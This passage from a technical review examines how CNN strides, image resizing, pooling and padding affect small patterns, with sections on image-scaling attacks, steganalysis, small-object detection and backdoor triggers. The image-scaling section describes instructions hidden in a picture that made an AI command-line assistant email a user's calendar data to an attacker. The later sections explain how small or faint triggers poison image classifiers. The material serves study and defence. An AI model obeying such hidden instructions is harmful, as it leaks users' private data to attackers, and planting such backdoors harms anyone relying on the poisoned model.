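Two later designs remove the dependence on position more completely. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) select which grid of positions to keep based on the image, for example the grid with the largest values. This rule keeps 2, 2 from both 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0, 2, 0, 2. With small changes to the padding, their networks gave the same answer for every shift tested, without losing accuracy. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) replaced the ReLU with polynomial functions, which create less new fine structure, and extended the blurring to these activation steps. Their network gives the same answer even after shifts by a fraction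 of a pixel.

### Resizing before the first layer

Resizing is more destructive than a stride because no learned filter comes before it. Shrinking a photograph from 4,032 pixels wide to 224 replaces each 18×18 block of pixels with a single pixel, so a mark 9 pixels wide becomes half a pixel wide.

The result depends on how the software shrinks the image. If it averages each block, a white 9×9 mark on black that lies inside one block becomes a single pixel at a quarter of full brightness. If the mark is split evenly across four blocks, each of the four pixels gets about a sixteenth. Averaging also erases any drawing inside the mark, because two marks with the same mean brightness produce the same pixel, and no network can then tell them apart.

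If the software instead copies one pixel from each block, the copied pixel has a one-in-four chance of falling on the mark. If it does, the mark appears as a white pixel at full brightness; otherwise, the mark disappears.

These numbers matter when comparing attacks on photographs with attacks on images that are already small, because a trigger must be 54 pixels wide in this photograph to be 3 pixels wide at the network's input.

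### Image-scaling attacks

Many common resizing methods also leave gaps. They calculate each output pixel from a small window of the original image, then move the window by the shrinking factor, so they skip pixels if that factor is larger than the window's width. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) examined the window widths in three widely used image libraries. The table shows two of these widths and the share of pixels that OpenCV reads with each when it shrinks an image by a factor of 18 in each direction.

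| Method | Width in OpenCV 4.1 | Share of pixels read | Width in Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 1.2% | 36 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4.9% | 72 |
| Lanczos | 8 | 19.8% | 108 |
| Area | 18 | 100% | 18 |

When Pillow shrinks an image, all its filters except nearest neighbour widen their window with the shrinking factor, so they don't skip pixels. Two systems with the same network can therefore treat the same small mark very differently if one uses Pillow and the other uses a library that keeps the window fixed.

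In an image-scaling attack, someone alters the few pixels that the resizing method uses, so that the shrunken image shows something different from the original. A person sees almost nothing unusual in the full-size image. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) demonstrated such attacks on cloud image services from Microsoft, Baidu and others. The attacks do not depend on the network's weaknesses, since the network may correctly label the shrunken image. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), an attacker can also use them to hide a backdoor trigger in training images that becomes visible only after resizing.

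Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people to look for hidden pictures in such images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the altered images once the shrinking factor exceeded five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, the attack had to change so many pixels that participants always noticed the hidden picture.

More recent attacks target AI assistants that accept images. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes hiding written instructions in a picture so that they became readable only after the software shrank it. The instructions made Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, email a user's calendar data to an attacker. This worked because the configuration approved actions by connected apps without asking the user. Similar attacks worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark.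 In *Chameleon* (2025), an automated method that adjusted the image in response to the model's answers succeeded 84.5% of the time, versus an average of 32.1% for fixed images.

Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, which gives every pixel in the block equal weight. An attacker then has to change so much of the image to control the output that people are likely to notice. Traces of the attack can still remain in the shrunken image and may cause a wrong label. The researchers also developed a filter that replaces each pixel the resizing method would use with the median of the pixels around it. The filter is slower, but it removes the traces and lets the network recover the original label.

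Trail of Bits considers it unsafe to rely on choosing the least vulnerable resizing method. It advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users the image that the model receives. It also recommends that systems ask for confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tests images designed so that a model describes their hidden content at 64×64 pixels but not at the original 512×512. It shrinks them by a factor of eight with the Lanczos method. In the libraries above, the Lanczos window is at least eight pixels wide, so there would be no gaps between sampled pixels to exploit. Averaging could still make a coarse picture clearer by removing the fine detail that obscures it. Area scaling closes the gaps, but it probably can't prevent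 this.

### Messages hidden in pixel noise

Steganography hides messages in ordinary-looking files, and steganalysis tries to detect them. Hiding a message in an image may change many pixel values by only one level out of 256. A JPEG file stores each 8×8 block of pixels as a mixture of cosine patterns, and hiding a message slightly changes the amounts of some patterns. The changes can extend across the whole image, but their details are about one pixel in size. Steganalysis is therefore a good test of how early strides and pooling affect fine detail.

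According to *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025), current detectors of hidden data in images usually begin with filters or layers that suppress the picture and amplify small irregularities. *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019) introduced SRNet, which has no pooling in its front layers because pooling would suppress the hidden signal. SRNet was more accurate than earlier detectors, especially on JPEG files.

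In *ImageNet Pre-trained CNNs for JPEG Steganalysis*, Yousfi, Butora and colleagues (2020) retrained photo-classification networks to detect hidden messages. They then varied the early layers of one network, MixNet-S. They measured performance by a weighted area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, where 1 means perfect detection.

| Start of the network | Score |
|---|---|
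| 3×3 convolution, stride 1 | 0.9353 |
| 3×3 convolution, stride 2 | 0.9213 |
| 3×3 convolution, stride 1, then average pooling with stride 2 | 0.8445 |
| 3×3 convolution, stride 2, then average pooling with stride 2 | 0.8046 |

The second and third versions produce feature maps of the same size, but a stride after a filter lowers the score only slightly, while average pooling lowers it a lot. Yousfi and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the way averaging suppresses rapid changes. One convolution before the average is apparently not enough to protect the signal. A hidden message is irregular, so a single filter's response to it probably varies from pixel to pixel and still largely cancels in the average.

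*Deep Convolutional Neural Network to Detect J-UNIWARD* (2017), which tested detectors for one method of hiding data in JPEG images, found that convolutions with a stride of 2 worked clearly better than average or max pooling. However, it warned that a stride can skip some of the positions within each 8×8 block.

A second study, *Improving EfficientNet for JPEG Steganalysis* (Yousfi, Butora and colleagues, 2021), measured how much computation it takes to keep the full resolution for longer. Operation counts are in billions per image.

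| Network | Score | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet-18, unchanged | 0.877 | 9.5 |
| SE-ResNet-18 without the first stride and pooling | 0.942 | 144.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0, unchanged | 0.926 | 2.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 without the first stride | 0.928 | 8.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 without the first two strides | 0.936 | 30.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with four extra blocks before the first stride | 0.936 | 18.3 |

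The changed SE-ResNet-18 has the same number of weights as the original but needs 15 times as many operations. Its receptive field also shrinks from 435 pixels to 113, so this comparison, like the ResNet-34 experiment on CIFAR-10, can't show whether the finer maps or the smaller field helped.

The version of EfficientNet with extra blocks at full resolution helps separate the effect of receptive field size from that of discarding positions early. The last extra block has a stride of 2, so the later layers have the same spacing as before. The added convolutions widen the receptive field, yet detection improved slightly more than it did when both strides were removed (0.9362 compared with 0.9355). This supports the idea that the network needs several filters before it discards positions. Adding more than four blocks did not help further.

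An early stride does not always do serious harm. In the first study, a larger EfficientNet with its usual early stride scored 0.933, while the best version of SRNet scored 0.923. But when Yousfi and colleagues used another collection, of photographs strongly shrunk before messages were hidden in them, EfficientNets did worse than SRNet until the researchers kept more of the early layers at full resolution. They attribute the difference to the more complex content of shrunken photographs, where neighbouring pixels differ more and the hidden signal is harder to separate from the picture.

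Fine changes can be easy to detect even without a neural network. Mallet and Bas (2026), in *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, tested five methods that hide one picture inside another of the same size. A simple classifier, trained on statistics from a large set of hand-designed filters applied at full resolution, detected four of the methods with more than 99% accuracy and the fifth with 80%. These methods hide far more data than a short message needs, which makes them easier to detect.

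### Vision transformers and patch embedding

A vision transformer usually starts by cutting the image into squares of 16×16 pixels and multiplying the values in each square by a learned matrix. This step, called patch embedding, is a convolution with a kernel width of 16 and a stride of 16. It turns a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of units. Because the stride equals the kernel width, each pixel falls in exactly one square.

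A network with a large stride can still keep fine detail if it learns a kernel that responds to it. For example, if a checkerboard of +1 and −1 fills a patch, a kernel with the same alternating weights outputs 256, while a kernel with equal weights outputs zero.

When a network's first layer divides an image into non-overlapping patches, the number of kernels limits how much detail it can keep. A 16×16 colour patch contains 768 values. The ViT-B/16 transformer has 768 kernels in this layer, so it can in principle preserve all of them. The smaller ViT-S/16 has only 384, so many different patches must produce identical outputs, and attention in later layers cannot tell them apart. Training determines which differences the network loses, probably mostly fine ones, since fine detail accounts for little of the variation in ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt-T uses 4×4 patches, which contain 48 values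 each, and has 96 kernels, so its first layer can also in principle preserve every value.

Each position within a patch has its own weights, so moving a small mark by one pixel can change all the outputs. Position matters less in a convolution with stride 1, which applies the same weights to the mark wherever it appears. A 3×3 mark fits entirely inside one 16×16 patch at 196 of its 256 possible positions relative to the grid. At the other 60, it straddles two or four patches, and later layers have to combine the parts.

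## How pooling weakens a small pattern's effect on the output

A small pattern can remain detectable after resizing and every stride but still barely change the class scores, because many classifiers average their final feature maps, which mixes the response at one position with the responses everywhere else.

### The dilution calculation

For a 224-pixel image, a typical final map has 7×7 cells. Suppose a pattern raises one feature by $a$ in a single cell and changes nothing in the other 48. After global average pooling, the feature rises by $a/49$. On a 448-pixel image, the map has 14×14 cells, so a pattern of the same size in pixels raises the feature by only $a/196$. If the larger image is an enlargement of the same photograph, the pattern grows too and covers about four times as many cells, which prevents this loss.

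With a linear classifier, the image's score for a class is the average of the cells' scores. If one cell scores class A $m$ points higher than class B and the other 48 each score B half a point higher than A, the image's score is higher for A only if $m$ is more than 24. With 196 cells, $m$ must be more than 97.5.

Responses can be that large, because a ReLU has no upper limit and training can increase the weights. The size needed depends on the feature's values in the other cells. The detector for white 3×3 squares outputs zero wherever there is no square, so its average is above zero only if the image contains one. The final classifier can then make up for the division by 49 with a weight 49 times as large.

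Most features are less selective. If a feature varies independently between cells with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average over 49 cells has a standard deviation of $\sigma/7$. The pattern must add $7\sigma$ in its cell to shift the average by one of the average's standard deviations, or $14\sigma$ on the larger map. Averaging made the faint checkerboard easier to detect because it was in every window, but averaging makes a pattern in a single cell harder to detect.

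The calculation assumes that the pattern affects only one cell. In ResNet-50, nearly every final unit has a receptive field that covers the whole image, so a small pattern could in principle raise the feature in all 49 cells, and averaging would not weaken it. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, measured how far the evidence spreads by applying trained classifiers to each cell separately. In two transformers, Swin and MaxViT, the classifier gave the object's label to at least one cell outside the object in about 90% of ImageNet photographs. This fell to between 36% and 38% when the object was masked, so much of the evidence in those cells had come from the object. For ResNet-50, masking reduced the percentage only from 34.5% to 28.7%, which suggests that its evidence stays closer to the object.

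Karjauv also tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers often get wrong. The network labelled 7.2% of them correctly, but in 38.9% at least one cell had the correct label. Karjauv takes this as a sign that averaging causes many of the errors. But 38.9% is an optimistic estimate of what better pooling could achieve, because a photograph counts even if only one cell is correct, and the network would still have to select that cell from many wrong ones.

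### Other ways to pool

Maximum pooling over the whole map keeps only the largest response, so the number of cells makes no difference to a response that is already the largest. Log-sum-exp pooling, $\log \sum_i e^{h_i}$, is a smooth approximation of the maximum, where $h_i$ is the response in cell $i$. Attention-weighted pooling computes a weighted average:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

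A small network learns to calculate each cell's score $q_i$ from that cell's features. The table shows how much each method's output rises when one cell's response goes from 0 to $a$ and all the others stay at 0. The result for attention is for the case where each cell's score equals its response.

| Pooling | $a=2$, 49 cells | $a=2$, 196 cells | $a=10$, 49 cells | $a=10$, 196 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
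| Average | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.12 | 0.03 | 6.11 | 4.73 |
| Attention | 0.27 | 0.07 | 9.98 | 9.91 |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Log-sum-exp pooling and attention pooling both reduce a weak response to a small fraction of its size. Attention pooling preserves nearly all of a strong response, while log-sum-exp pooling preserves about 61% of it when pooling over 49 cells and 47% when pooling over 196.

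Maximum pooling gives the same output for one occurrence of a pattern as for fifty, and a single false response can determine that output. The largest chance response also grows slowly with the number of cells. For independent, normally distributed responses, it averages about $2.2\sigma$ above the mean with 49 cells and $2.7\sigma$ with 196.

Some networks use both kinds of pooling. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which identifies plant diseases, passes the average and the maximum of each feature map to its classifier. The average suits conditions that affect the whole leaf, such as nutrient deficiency, and the maximum suits local damage such as scab.

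### Finding one digit among hundreds

Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019), in *Needles in Haystacks*, tested how small an object can be before a classifier fails to learn it. They scattered handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels, over a blank canvas and trained networks to detect whether the image contained a 3. The training labels did not give the digit's location. Enlarging the canvas from 64 to 1,024 pixels a side reduced the object-to-image ratio, the object's share of the image area, from 19.1% to 0.075%. They increased the number of other digits from 2 to about 400 to keep the canvas equally crowded. A second test used images of tissue with and without breast-cancer metastases.

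The networks were variants of BagNet with receptive fields of 9, 33 or 177 pixels and one of the four pooling methods above. With 11,276 training images, half of them containing a 3, the best networks reached reasonable accuracy on the digits at ratios above 0.3%. On the tissue images, they needed ratios above 1%. At smaller ratios, accuracy was poor or no better than guessing. More training images helped, especially at small ratios, but the number needed rose steeply as the ratio fell. Networks with more feature maps also did better on the digits, but not with only about 3,000 training images.

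These thresholds do not apply to every small pattern, because the larger canvases also contained more digits that could be mistaken for a 3. Suppose a detector makes that mistake on one in 400 other digits. It would give a false alarm on about 6% of the images without a 3 when the ratio is 1.2%, but on about 63% at the smallest ratio. A 3×3 backdoor trigger in a 224×224-pixel image has a ratio of 0.018%, but it may be easier to learn than a 3 among other digits if nothing else in the images looks like it.

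On the digits, receptive fields of 33 and 177 pixels clearly outperformed the 9-pixel field, which is too small to contain a whole digit. On the tissue images, the 9-pixel field did best. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that fine texture is enough to recognise the metastases, and that wider fields pick up misleading correlations. But each of their tissue training sets contained only 20 to 235 different lesions, so the tissue result is less certain.

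The choice of pooling made little difference to accuracy on the digits at large ratios. At small ratios, maximum pooling did best on the digits, while average and attention pooling did best on the tissue.

Some networks learned the training images but failed on new ones. Others could not learn the training images of digits, and their accuracy stayed close to chance. This second failure became more common as the ratio fell, and maximum pooling was the most resistant. All the networks could memorise the same number of images of random noise, so they did not lack capacity.

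One possible explanation is the way pooling distributes the gradient during training. Average pooling sends every cell an equal share, whether or not the cell contains the 3. The largest canvas produces more than 10,000 cells, so very little of the gradient reaches the cells that contain the 3. Maximum pooling sends the whole gradient for each feature to a single cell, which is more useful if that cell contains the 3.

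Average pooling does not always prevent a network from learning local patterns. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 on images that each contained three to five shapes but had a label for only one. When applied to individual cells, the classifier gave the label of a shape in the image to 94% of the cells that overlapped a shape.

### Finer feature maps for object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. Most detectors avoid global pooling and make separate predictions at different positions, so they don't average a small object's response with the rest of the image. The spacing between these positions can still cause problems. If they are 32 pixels apart, several small objects may share the same one.

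In later layers, features become richer but cells are farther apart. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, combined the rich features of late layers with the close spacing of early ones. Their network enlarges its coarsest map, adds it to the next finer one, and repeats this down to the finest map in the pyramid. According to *A Survey of Modern Object Detection Literature using Deep Learning* (2018), a 3×3 convolution then produces the final version of each map. The detector runs on every final map, and each map handles a different range of object sizes.

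YOLO26, a recent convolutional detector, also makes predictions from several maps. For a 640-pixel image, maps with strides of 8, 16 and 32 have 80×80, 40×40 and 20×20 cells, or 8,400 in total. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that even the finest map can be too coarse for training on small objects. Earlier YOLO detectors learned to find an object only from cells whose centres lay inside its box. With centres 8 pixels apart, a randomly placed 4×4 box contains a centre only a quarter of the time, and the detector learned nothing from an object whose box contained none.

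YOLO26 solves this by enlarging very small boxes when it chooses which cells to train. If a side is shorter than the smallest stride, the method lengthens it, by default to the second-smallest stride. For example, a 4×4 box becomes 16×16 and contains about four cell centres on the finest map. The detector still learns to predict the original box.

### The gap between small and large objects

On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, small objects cover less than 32×32 pixels and large ones more than 96×96. The usual score is average precision, which is high if a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by a required amount, and the score is averaged over requirements from 50% to 95%. *EdgeCrafter* (2026) lists results for YOLO26, and Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) give results for their transformer-based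 detector in *RF-DETR*.

| Detector | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-M | 36.2 | 56.9 | 68.5 | 52.5 |
| YOLO26-X | 41.3 | 61.2 | 72.7 | 56.9 |
| RF-DETR 2XL | 43.2 | 64.9 | 76.2 | 60.1 |

Even the best of the three scores 33 points lower on small objects than on large ones. Its overall score is slightly above the 59.4 that *GTR* (2026) reported for its best detector in September 2026.

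Scoring accounts for part of the gap. If a detector places a 16×16 box two pixels too far right and two pixels too low, the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) is 62%. The same error on a 100×100 box leaves an overlap of 92%. A detector can therefore recognise a small object and still fail most of the overlap requirements.

The gap can be much wider in other kinds of images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), no detector scored above 10% on small objects seen from the air, while all the untuned models scored at least 58% on large images of people. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) reports that all five architectures tested scored three to four times as high on large objects as on small ones.

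Higher input resolution mainly improves the detection of small objects. When Robinson and colleagues reduced the input to one version of RF-DETR from 640 to 576 pixels, its score fell by 1.1 points on small objects and by 0.1 on large ones. Such differences may not show in the overall score. In the grape study, higher resolution significantly improved the detection of small objects but did not change the overall score. For the insects in *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026), higher resolution raised the score on small objects from 0.383 to 0.410 but lowered it on medium ones from 0.526 to 0.500.

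Large receptive fields can be useful for detecting small objects. *MKSNet* (Zhang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) uses large kernels to find small objects in satellite images, because the surroundings can help distinguish a roundabout from a storage tank.

### How padding reveals position

Even in a network with only convolutions and global pooling, stride and the borders of the image make the output depend on where a pattern is.

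A kernel of width 3 with weights 1, 0, 0 copies the pixel to the left of each position. With one zero of padding on each side, the first output is a padding zero and the last is a copy of the second-to-last pixel, so no output depends on the last pixel. If a row is black except for one white pixel, maximum pooling over the whole row therefore gives 0 when that pixel is at the right end and 1 when it is anywhere else. Twenty of these convolutions in sequence would discard the last twenty pixels, so a deep network can detect position far from the border.

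In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed that networks can learn to detect where a pattern is in an image. They placed small photographs in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black square, added a black border around the square, and trained networks to tell the two positions apart. ResNet-18 could still do so with a 128-pixel border, which put the photographs further from the edge than any pixel in a 224-pixel image can be. BagNet-33 could do so only when the photographs were close to the edge.

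In another experiment, the task was to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and the others were near the bottom. A network with ordinary zero padding was 99.8% accurate on similar test images, but only 8.4% accurate when the vertical positions were swapped. It had mostly learned to use the blocks' vertical position instead of their left-right order.

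Removing the padding lowered accuracy on the swapped images to 0.2%, because pixels near the border then fall into fewer windows. Adding enough padding for every weight in the kernel to reach every pixel gave 89.7% accuracy on both test sets. On shifted photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, the extra padding raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.4% to 82.7%, but ResNet-101 gained less than one point.

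In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) looked for position information in networks already trained on ImageNet. They kept the networks' weights fixed and trained one extra convolutional layer to predict how far to the right each position was. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the extra layer worked directly on the image. The networks' correlations were also high for completely black images, which contain no clues to position. Without padding, VGG-16's correlation fell to 0.38. That drop may overstate the role of padding, because the network had been trained with padding.

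If a backdoor trigger is always in the same corner during training, a network can learn to respond to it only there, even if the network ends in global pooling.

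## How trigger size and network architecture affect backdoor attacks

An attacker who can choose where to put a trigger can use one that works only in one corner. The earliest backdoored image classifiers used triggers in a fixed corner, the simplest of which was a single pixel. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added one bright pixel to the bottom-right corner of some 28×28 images of handwritten digits, changed their labels, and trained a small network on the resulting dataset. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. In every case, the network gave the false label to at least 99.9% of the triggered test images, and its error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

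### How a network detects one pixel

This network has two convolutional layers with 5×5 kernels, a stride of 1 and no padding, each followed by 2×2 average pooling. A pixel in the middle of the image lies in 25 windows of the first layer, but the corner pixel lies in only one, so it affects one unit in each of the 16 feature maps. After the second pooling layer, the corner pixel can affect one cell in each of 32 maps, or 32 of the 512 values that go to the fully connected layers. Each of those cells has a receptive field of 16×16 pixels, and the trigger fills 1/256 of it.

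This is enough because the corner is dark in all ordinary images, as Gu and colleagues had checked. A kernel with a large weight in its bottom-right position responds strongly to the bright pixel and hardly at all to a dark corner. The two pooling layers divide the response by 16, but later weights can make up for that, and the fully connected layer has separate weights for the corner cell. In the trained networks, the researchers found first-layer kernels that seemed to detect only the trigger.

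Gu and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign detector, using triggers about the size of a sticky note on the sign. The detector labelled stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when the trigger was a plain yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a picture of a flower, so the drawing inside the trigger made little difference. This network had no first-layer kernels that served only the trigger, but some units in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. They suggest that the network built its trigger detector over several layers because the signs and their triggers appeared at many sizes and angles.

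### Trigger size when most of the network is frozen

Abad and colleagues tested the effect of trigger size under transfer learning, in which someone retrains part of an existing network for a new task. They used ResNet-152, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, all trained on ImageNet. In all but AlexNet, they froze the convolutional weights and trained only the last fully connected layer and the batch normalisation layers.

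The researchers placed black, white or green square triggers in the middle or one of the four corners of the image. The squares' sides were 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, and 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training images contained them. The researchers repeated each run five times and also tried two faint image-wide triggers. The paper reports a total of 11,120 backdoored models. That total includes green squares on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the paper says elsewhere that they used green squares only on the other two datasets. Without green squares on MNIST, the total would be 9,920.

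The researchers enlarged the original images because the networks need larger inputs. The table gives the width of the squares in the enlarged images, before rounding to whole pixels.

| Dataset | Image side (pixels) | 4% | 6% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes of photographs) | 224 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 17.9 |

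The trigger's size affected the attack's success more than the share of training images altered. When a black square was added to the bottom-right corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack success rate on ResNet-152 rose from 40% with a 6% square to more than 90% with an 8% square. In another setting, a larger square raised GoogLeNet's rate from around 10% to more than 80%. Altering more images could raise the success rate a lot when the square was small, but made little difference when it was large.

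These results do not indicate a fixed minimum width in pixels. With the square in the middle of the image, the success rates of ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet stayed around 10% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the square's side reached 8% of the image's width. That is 5 pixels on MNIST and 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, where a 5-pixel square failed. The kernels and strides were the same, so a limit set by the architecture would have been the same number of pixels on both datasets.

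How well a trigger worked depended heavily on the images. A black square in the corner of an MNIST image usually changes nothing, because the background is already black. On TinyImageNet, squares in the middle worked, but those in the corners mostly had success rates near 0%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked better in the corners. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because the subject is usually centred in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not in TinyImageNet. They also think the effect of position is a sign that convolutional networks use absolute location, which padding can reveal.

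Covering the whole image did not make a trigger easier to learn. The two image-wide triggers were a nearly invisible pattern that differed from image to image and a slight warping. With 2% of the images altered, the pattern reached at most 90% and the warping at most 59%, compared with 99% for the squares. With 0.5% altered, the maximums were 50% for the pattern and 12% for the warping.

Freezing the convolutional layers probably makes trigger size more important. Training can't create a new kernel to detect the square trigger, so the trigger has to change features that the network already computes. ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet then average those features over the final map, which has 4×4 cells for a 128-pixel image. This averaging weakens a change confined to a few cells.

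### Why AlexNet resisted

AlexNet was the hardest of the four networks to backdoor on all three datasets. The 11×11 kernels and stride of 4 in its first layer don't seem to explain this. The stride leaves no gaps, because every pixel away from the border falls into two or three overlapping windows in each direction. On CIFAR-10, a 5-pixel square always fits inside at least one window. A 10-pixel square does so in only a quarter of positions, yet AlexNet learned large squares more easily than small ones.

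The backdoor's success also depended on which layers were trained. When Abad and colleagues trained only AlexNet's last layer, the success rate was nearly 0%. When they trained all three fully connected layers, the network began to learn the backdoor, but success still depended heavily on the trigger's size. With a white square in the bottom-left corner of MNIST images, the success rate was around 10% when the square's sides were 4% or 6% of the image's side length, and up to 80% when they were 8%. The paper is inconsistent about whether some of AlexNet's convolutional layers were also retrained.

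The researchers suspected that networks with more capacity are easier to backdoor, since VGG-19 has the most units of the four and was usually the most vulnerable. But capacity could not explain everything, because training more of AlexNet's layers made a large difference. They also suspected dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. AlexNet applies it directly to the output of its convolutional layers, while VGG-19 applies it only between fully connected layers. They were not certain and left the cause open.

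Batch normalisation may also have played a part. The versions of ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet in this study have batch normalisation layers throughout, and the researchers kept them trainable. Each layer can strengthen, weaken or shift a feature map, so these networks could adapt at every depth. AlexNet has no such layers, which could explain why the attack failed completely when only its last layer was trainable, but not why it remained more resistant afterwards.

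### When the attacker trains the whole network

Trigger size made much less difference in *TrojanZoo*, which compared eight attacks. Enlarging an 80% transparent trigger from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels on 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 images raised the success of most attacks by less than 10%. The exception, an attack that uses the reflection of another image as its trigger, gained more than 30%. Transparency mattered more than size, and most attacks became much less successful once the trigger was over 60% transparent.

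These triggers were 6% to 16% as wide as the image, mostly larger than the squares that Abad and colleagues used. *TrojanZoo* also tested opaque 3×3 triggers on 224-pixel ImageNet photographs, where they were only 1.3% as wide as the image. The BadNets method still succeeded 90.0% of the time, and the seven other attacks between 82.6% and 100%. On TinyImageNet images of the same width, squares three to six times as wide mostly failed in the corners. These results suggest that the difference is not simply due to size no longer mattering above 8%.

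Transfer learning is a more likely explanation for the conflict. In *TrojanZoo*, the attacker trains the convolutional layers, which can develop kernels that detect the trigger. In the study by Abad and colleagues, those layers came from ordinary ImageNet training and stayed fixed. They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch, and their results with AlexNet are consistent with this.

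Freezing layers protects a network only if the frozen layers are clean. *TrojanZoo* also measured how well a backdoor survives when a victim retrains a network that already contains it. Retraining only the classifier barely changed the success rate of the BadNets method, from 72.4% to 72.3%. Retraining every layer reduced it to 30.4%.

The explanation remains untested, because neither study planted the same triggers in the same network both ways. The studies also used different images, versions of the networks and training procedures. *TrojanZoo* used only ten ImageNet classes, for example, while TinyImageNet has 200. Their results on architecture also differ. Abad and colleagues usually found VGG the most vulnerable, but in *TrojanZoo* it was the least vulnerable of three architectures and ResNet was the most vulnerable. *TrojanZoo* suggests that ResNet's skip connections pass on the trigger's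 signal more effectively.

One *TrojanZoo* experiment scattered a trigger's nine pixels at random over the image instead of placing them in a 3×3 square. This raised the success rate of the BadNets attack from 72.4% to 97.6%, while two attacks that had reached 100% with the square fell to 97.6% and 94.5%. *TrojanZoo* suggests that free placement gives an attack more room to optimise its trigger, but BadNets does not optimise its trigger. It may have improved because isolated pixels stand out more from their surroundings than adjacent ones.

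A better-optimised attack can partly compensate for a small trigger. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* still made a detector mislabel objects 75% of the time at the smallest trigger scale, which was a tenth of the largest. The two comparison methods lost more of their effectiveness as the trigger shrank.

### A faint pattern with one-pixel detail

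In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a trigger that covers the whole image but has details only one pixel wide. It makes neighbouring pixels alternately slightly brighter and darker, by 10 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. They altered only training images that already belonged to the attacker's class, so every label stayed correct. Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant, because the network can learn the label from the ordinary content of the image and ignore the trigger.

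ResNet-18 classified 95.7% of triggered test images as the attacker's class when 20 of the 50,000 training images were altered, and 74.4% when only one was. On 224-pixel photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the success rate was 83.8%, but this took a stronger pattern (16 levels) and 520 altered images, 40% of the training images in the attacker's class.

Yang and colleagues then compared several patterns on CIFAR-10, each covering the whole 32×32-pixel image. They kept the strength and the number of altered images the same for every pattern.

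| Pattern | Detail size (pixels) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random colour noise | 1 | 0.6% |
| Random brighter and darker pixels | 1 | 4.2% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 2 | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes | 1 | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes | 1 | 84.0% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 1 | 95.7% |

The extent is 32 pixels in every row, so it can't explain these differences. The two checkerboards differ only in detail size, and the finer one was much easier to learn. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a pattern that reverses at every pixel stands out, even if it is faint. Two-pixel blocks are more like ordinary edges and textures. An older attack that adds a smooth wave across the whole image reached only 0.4% with 20 altered images, but 92.5% with 500 images and its original settings.

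Detecting the checkerboard does not require a wide receptive field either. The pattern repeats every two pixels, so a 3×3 kernel covers a full repeat, and averaging over the image can combine the faint responses, as in the earlier checkerboard example.

Yang and colleagues measure how unusual a pattern is mainly by how much neighbouring pixels differ:

$$E = \sum_{(i,j)} (g_i - g_j)^2,$$

where $g_i$ is +1 if the pattern brightens pixel $i$ and −1 if it darkens it, and the sum covers all horizontal and vertical neighbours. The single-pixel checkerboard has the largest possible total, because every pair differs. In both kinds of stripes, in the 2×2 blocks and in the random brighter and darker pixels, about half the pairs differ. The measure therefore picks out the most successful pattern, but it gives almost the same total to four patterns whose success rates range from 4% to 84%.

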